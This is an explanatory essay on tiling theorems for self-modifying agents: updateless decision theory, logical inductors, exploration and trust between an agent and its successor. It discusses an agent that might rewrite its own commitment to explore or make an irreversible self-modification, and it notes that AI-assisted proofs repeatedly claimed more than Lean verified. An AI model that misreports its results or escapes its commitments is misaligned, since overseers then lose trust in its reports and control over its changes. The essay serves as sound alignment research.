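A 2026 follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, suggests that Demski's mechanism might also help with separate successors, but its own results still assume that the earlier and later agent share one set of probabilities. If the successor has its own probabilities, the parent might tell it which questions those probabilities must be accurate on, instead of trying to predict what it will do. The paper raises this idea under open questions and doesn't prove it.

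### Do updateless and ordinary theories disagree?

All three theorems are about UDT, so they will matter less to someone who thinks that agents shouldn't choose by their prior. Many people feel, for example, that handing over $10 after Omega's coin has landed heads is a waste.

One way to reconcile UDT with ordinary decision theories is to say that UDT is about which policy is best to have, while ordinary theories are about which action is best in the situation you are in. On this view, you can consistently say that paying is the better policy and that refusing is the right act.

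The two questions are hard to separate for an agent that can rewrite itself, because adopting a policy is one of its actions. Before the flip, an ordinary theory recommends becoming an agent that pays, and so recommends its own replacement. Demski and colleagues consider such a theory in some sense inconsistent. A defender of ordinary theories can answer that becoming an agent that acts wrongly is sometimes useful, but that this doesn't make the act right. That answer may save the theory as an account of rational action, but the defender still concedes that an agent using the theory doesn't tile in such problems.

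Another argument for UDT is that, over many runs of the problem, agents that pay gain $45 on average and agents that refuse gain nothing. This is less decisive than it looks, because the average includes the tails outcomes, and the dispute is over whether those should still count after the coin lands heads. An agent that cares only about what happens in the world it is in has no obvious reason to judge its choice by that average.

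However, UDT does not require an agent to ignore evidence. In a discussion under the post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky and the post's author agree on this. An updateless agent can let its action depend on what it learns whenever its prior favors doing so, and it may decline to do so when others could exploit that dependence.

Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variation on counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice flips first. If Omega asks only what the agent would do after the flips it actually saw, a UDT 1.1 agent uses those flips to estimate the chance of heads, h. Paying gains an expected 100(1 − h) and costs an expected 10h, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over every set of practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what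 the flips showed. So the agent updates on the practice flips exactly when Omega's own reasoning does.

The harder problem for UDT is where the prior comes from. An ordinary theory needs only the agent's present beliefs, but UDT also needs a prior for judging every policy, and its recommendations can depend on that prior. If your prior in the original problem had given heads a 95 percent chance, the policy of paying would have been worth $5 − $9.50 = −$4.50, and UDT would have recommended refusing. The original problem supplies a prior by specifying a fair coin, but most situations don't come with one. Someone has to decide what the agent should count as known from the start, including which mathematical truths.

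## Does the trust survive when the agent cannot work everything out?

An agent whose prior obeys the usual laws of probability gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it is certain of. This property, called logical omniscience, removes the problem that a tiling theorem should solve. A program's code determines what it does with a given input, so a logically omniscient parent that knows its successor's code already knows what the successor will do. In the register example, it would know about 2 and 6 before building anything.

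Theorem 3 has the same difficulty. Its agent knows its own decision rule, so if it also knows its own probabilities and can work out everything that follows from both, it knows what it will do later. Demski and colleagues therefore want a theorem for agents with limited computing power, which need probabilities for statements they have not yet proved or refuted.

### Prices for unproved statements

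Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical inductors for this purpose in 2016. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a logical inductor as setting prices for mathematical sentences each day, as if they were stocks, while a slow deductive process proves theorems.

Suppose a share pays 1 if its sentence is true, and a logical inductor charges 0.2 for a share in each claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. If sevens make up a tenth of the digits, as they seem to, a trader that keeps selling these shares gains about 0.1 per share on average, and its total gain grows without limit. A logical inductor must set prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit this way, so it has to lower the price to about 0.1. It can move the price to 0 or 1 once it learns the digit.

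This is weaker than the traditional standard, which requires that no bookmaker can offer you bets that together guarantee a loss. The traditional standard tacitly assumes that the bookmaker knows only what you know. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can always take money from someone who hasn't, so Demski and colleagues require only that such bets be hard to find.

A logical inductor can also help with the paradoxes of self-description that Theorem 3 leaves unresolved. One example is the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the agent knows exactly what probability it gives the sentence, then 0.3 makes the sentence true, so it should get 1, and 0.7 makes it false, so it should get 0.

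The 2013 framework of Christiano and colleagues avoids the contradiction because the agent doesn't know its own probabilities exactly. The agent can give the sentence probability 0.5 and be certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, without knowing whether it is below 0.5. Unlike that framework, a logical inductor can run on a real computer. It also has useful properties for reasoning about its own beliefs.

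### Self-trust for a fixed number of steps

In 2018 Sam Eisenstat proved a restricted tiling theorem for logical inductors. The agent chooses 0 or 1 each day, forever, and a known function computes its utility from the whole sequence of choices. Later choices affect utility less and less, so the theorem rescales it each day to keep the differences from vanishing. The agent considers letting another algorithm make its next few choices before taking over again. In the limit, it expects no gain from doing so.

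For a single day, the argument has three steps:

1. "Whatever I do today" is worth as much to the agent as the specific action it will in fact take. This is the key assumption.
2. That action is worth at least as much as B's action, because the agent picks the action with the higher expected utility.
3. B's action is worth as much as "whatever B does today", because the agent can calculate what B does.

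Tomorrow's self can go through the same steps. Today's agent can rely on the result because, in the limit, an inductor's current expectations match what it expects its later expectations to be. Repeating the argument extends the trust to any fixed number of days.

The key assumption must hold even if B chose the preceding actions, and the number of such pasts doubles with each extra day, reaching 1,024 for ten days. The assumption can also fail, for example in an environment that predicts the agent's choice and gives 1 only for the other choice. "Whatever I do" is then worth 0, but the agent can recalculate what the other choice would have given, and it comes to value each specific choice at 0.5.

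The horizon can't simply grow with time, because the inductor might need longer and longer to get each new equality approximately right. Long chains of trust are also fragile. Suppose a swimmer would reach a distant island by keeping going for 300 stretches, but has only a 99 percent chance of continuing through each stretch. The swimmer then has about a 5 percent chance of arriving, and may sensibly stay on the beach.

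The restriction on B matters more. The agent has to calculate B's actions in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover an algorithm that reacts to what it observes or uses the inductor's own future prices. The agent learns to prefer its own choices to those of rivals it can already predict, whereas the Vingean principle is about trusting an agent whose choices it can't predict.

### The exploration dilemma

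*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, from the same year, looks only one step ahead. At each step, the agent picks an action and the program that will make the next decision. If four conditions hold exactly, a maximizer will keep choosing maximizers:

- The agent values "whatever I do" as highly as the specific action it goes on to take.
- The environment is fair, so finding out that the agent takes an action is not itself bad news about what that action will achieve.
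- By the next step, the agent can compute what any rival program would do, and can copy it.
- If the agent supposes that some statement is true, what it then expects to expect at the next step equals what it expects now.

The third condition is there because even a fair environment can give the agent a reason to change. Suppose the environment rewards a dance that the agent only half remembers, and another program knows the steps. If the agent can see the program's next move, it can copy that move and remain a maximizer. Otherwise, it may do better by becoming the program. So this proof also requires working out the other program's move, but here the agent's next self must do it.

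The fourth condition is demanding because it requires the next self to know whether a supposition is true. For example, let utility be 1 if a coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. Supposing heads, the agent expects a utility of 1, but it also expects that a next self who hasn't seen the coin will still expect 0.5. The condition requires these two figures to match. A commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true sentences, namely those that its deductive process can neither prove nor refute. The post's author replied that the proof needs only statements settled by the next step, but later became less confident even of that version.

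The proof also depends on comparing actions by conditional expectation, which requires dividing by the probability of taking the action. The result is undefined if that probability is 0, and if it is 0.001, an error of 0.001 in the numerator changes the result by 1.

One remedy is for the agent to explore, but this has the drawback that Everitt and colleagues pointed out. Suppose one action is worth 10 and another 4, and the agent takes the worse one 1 percent of the time. It averages 9.94, while a successor that never explores gets 10. The proof requires the agent's choice to be at least as good as every alternative, and exploration violates that requirement.

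But an agent that stops exploring may never discover that the second action has become worth 20. A false belief can also persist because it leads the agent to avoid the action that would refute it.

Exploring less and less often helps only if the agent never stops altogether. If it explores on day t with probability 1/t, it can expect about ten explorations in the first 10,000 days, and the expected number grows without limit. If the probability is 1/t², it can expect fewer than two explorations ever. The guarantees for inductors that *Probabilistic Tiling* relies on hold only if the expected number of explorations grows without limit.

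*coherent care*, an essay written in preparation for a further tiling theorem, considers giving the agent a "trembling hand", so that it takes every action with some small probability, and then letting that probability shrink toward zero. The conditional expectations are well defined as long as that probability is above zero. Another option is to forbid the agent from choosing any action that it gives probability 0. But then a decision problem could force the agent to take an action by giving it beliefs that assign probability 0 to all the others.

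### A prior that is still being calculated

Limited computation creates a further problem for an updateless agent, because UDT judges policies by the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want the agent to treat the results of its calculations like the practice flips in their version of counterfactual mugging, and so act on them whenever its prior favors doing so.

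Applying UDT in this way first requires defining what counts as an observation. An agent's beliefs change as it thinks, even when nothing new reaches its senses, so Demski and colleagues count its entire list of prices as the observation. But a sentence stating the whole list is much longer than any sentence on it, so the inductor has no price for that sentence.

Eisenstat's unpublished proposal, Bayesian logical induction, supplies probabilities for these oversized sentences. It requires a sentence's probability today to be the average of its possible probabilities tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. If a sentence is equally likely to have probability 0.9 or 0.3 tomorrow, it must have probability 0.6 today. The agent then moves to tomorrow's probabilities by an ordinary update on observing the full list of them.

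The requirement is too easy to satisfy, however. An agent could be certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's, and then every real change in price would be an event to which it had given probability 0. Demski and colleagues therefore propose two further constraints:

- Beliefs about quantities should fit together, so that the expected value of A plus B equals the expected value of A plus the expected value of B.
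- To the extent that the agent believes a general claim, it should believe each instance, even if the instance is a very long sentence. Martín Soto suggested this constraint, called universal instantiation.

They conjecture that some version of these constraints would let UDT 1.0 work with limited computation and allow more realistic tiling results. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski in 2023 produced a form of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

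### Errors that average out

The next attempt was *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which was online by June 2026 on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics. Ed is presumably Eduard Kapelko, because the site also lists as Ed's own an experiment from *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025), which has Kapelko as its sole author.

The paper lets Faith in Joint Argmax, the weak point of Theorem 3, fail by some amount ε. In the example with L worth 6 and R worth 4, the agent that gave each an even chance preferred the rewrite by 1 unit. If it gives L a 99 percent chance instead, it values the later choice at 5.98 and prefers the rewrite by only 0.02. The proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax once, so an error of ε there leads to an error of ε in the conclusion.

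The agent may also be unsure whether the action that is best on its own belongs to the best pair, or whether it will follow its own rule. These errors add up too. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the three errors are at most 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, the agent prefers a self-modification by at most 0.07.

The paper makes the errors shrink by having the agent face the same kind of decision over many rounds. It uses a theory of learning that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023. Suppose the best pair of actions is worth 0.7 on average. A hypothesis that recommends this pair and predicts a reward of 0.69 will pass every test, so the agent must eventually expect at least 0.69 from its own choice. The theory also requires the agent's rewards to match or exceed its expectations on average, so its average reward reaches 0.69. The same argument works for any figure below 0.7,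 so the average shortfall from 0.7 goes to zero.

The paper treats this shortfall in reward as the error in Faith in Joint Argmax, but the two can differ. An agent that always chooses L has no shortfall, yet if it had assigned only a 50% probability to choosing L, it would still undervalue that choice by 1. The paper separately requires the agent's beliefs to match what happens in the long run. This should remove the error, because an agent that always chooses L should learn to expect L, but that step isn't explicit in the proof.

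There are three routes from here to a tiling result.

**Independent branches.** The first route assumes that the agent's present action is no evidence about its later action, and that one present action is best whatever the later action is. The paper gives an example of what goes wrong without independence. Action A yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the later action, and action B yields 0.8 or 0.1. A is better by 0.1 for either later action. But if the bad later action accompanies A and the good one accompanies B, A yields 0.2 and B yields 0.8. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, since a predictor puts a large sum in one box only if it expects you to leave a smaller sum alone.

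The **domination** route drops independence and requires only that the agent's current action be the best choice whatever action comes later. The agent can check this condition from its own estimates, but it may miss the best outcome overall if it restricts itself to cases that meet the condition. The button game doesn't meet it, because pressing green now is best if green is pressed later, and pressing red now is best if red is pressed later.

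Both routes also need a premise that the paper calls Action-Coordination Honesty, which assumes most of the result. It requires that the present action with the highest true value not be a self-modification. This is already the tiling conclusion, but stated for true values instead of the agent's estimates. Learning adds only that the estimates come to agree with the true values.

**A commitment to explore.** The last route needs neither that premise nor any special pattern in the payoffs. The agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. Each pair's average payoff must also stay constant over time. By Fine-Grained Fairness, a self-modification is worth exactly as much as some pair of ordinary actions, so it can't be worth more than the best pair. An agent that already does nearly as well as the best pair therefore has almost nothing to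 gain from modifying itself.

This is the strongest of the three results, but it solves the button game partly by changing the agent. The agent in the paper's learning model picks the later action from the pair of actions it estimates to be best, then picks a present action to match. It presses green twice because it plans both presses together, as UDT 1.1 would. The original UDT 1.0 agent would still press red at q = 0.2.

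All three routes keep the limit of one policy-point per modification. They also value the later choice at the current round's prices, which avoids nested expectations but means the agent is not trusting a later self that has had more time to think.

### An average is not a promise about every round

Suppose the agent's preference for modifying itself at round t is at most 1/√t. This bound falls from 1 at the first round to 0.1 at round 100 and 0.01 at round 10,000, and its average over those 10,000 rounds is about 0.02. A small preference is still enough to make the agent modify itself, because a maximizer takes the option with the highest estimate even if it is ahead by only 0.001.

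The theorems also allow large preferences, provided they are rare. An agent could prefer modification by the full 1 unit at rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever. Over the first 10,000 rounds, these five preferences add 0.0005 to the average.

The paper shows that if there is a clear gap between the best pair and the next best, the share of rounds in which the agent picks the best pair approaches 100 percent. If the gap is 0.1 and the average shortfall so far is 0.02, the agent could have picked a worse pair in up to a fifth of the rounds. Even when the share approaches 100 percent, the agent could still pick a worse pair infinitely many times.

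Exploration makes such exceptions likely. Suppose the button game is scaled so that two greens are worth 1, two reds 0.5 and a mixed pair 0, and the agent explores whenever the round number is a perfect square. It then explores in 100 of the first 10,000 rounds. If it tries the four pairs equally often, exploration adds only about 0.006 to the average loss, but in 50 of those rounds the agent gets nothing. If it knew that such a round was coming, it would have a reason to rewrite the response that exploration was about to impose. The theorem assumes the commitment to explore, so it doesn't show that the agent would want to keep that commitment.

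One irreversible modification may end the process, because a different agent then makes the decisions and an average over the original agent's future rounds no longer describes anything that happens. The paper's only remark on irreversible modification is that exploring doesn't require it, because the agent can try the equivalent pair of ordinary actions instead. That makes learning safer, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing such a modification in a bad round. Preventing this would require a bound that holds in every round and a rule that the agent modifies itself only for a gain larger than the bound.

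### A successor with its own prices

*Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open the case where the successor runs its own logical inductor. In that case, the parent has to decide how far to trust probabilities it didn't compute.

Demski has since turned to this question. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training program MATS, he now gives updateless theory a lower priority and asks when one inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI.

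Philosophers have a theory of when to defer to an expert. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) summarizes it as saying that three things are equivalent under standard conditions: you adopt the expert's probabilities when you learn them, you are willing to let the expert decide for you, and you expect the expert to be more accurate than you are. These requirements are close to the condition under which the parent with the noisy option could approve a maximizing successor. The equivalence assumes that you and the expert want the same things, as a parent and a successor with the same utility function do.

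*what comes with cheap math*, a post online by July 2026, reports on what appears to be the same project. Its author and Anson Berns have been adapting weaker versions of these results to logical inductors and testing which kinds of successor meet the resulting standard of trust. They worked with AI models and checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The author several times found a large gap between the result as described and the statement Lean had verified, and expects to find more.

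The setup also lacks some of what the updateless theorems were meant to provide. Its agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the model leaves out self-fulfilling predictions.
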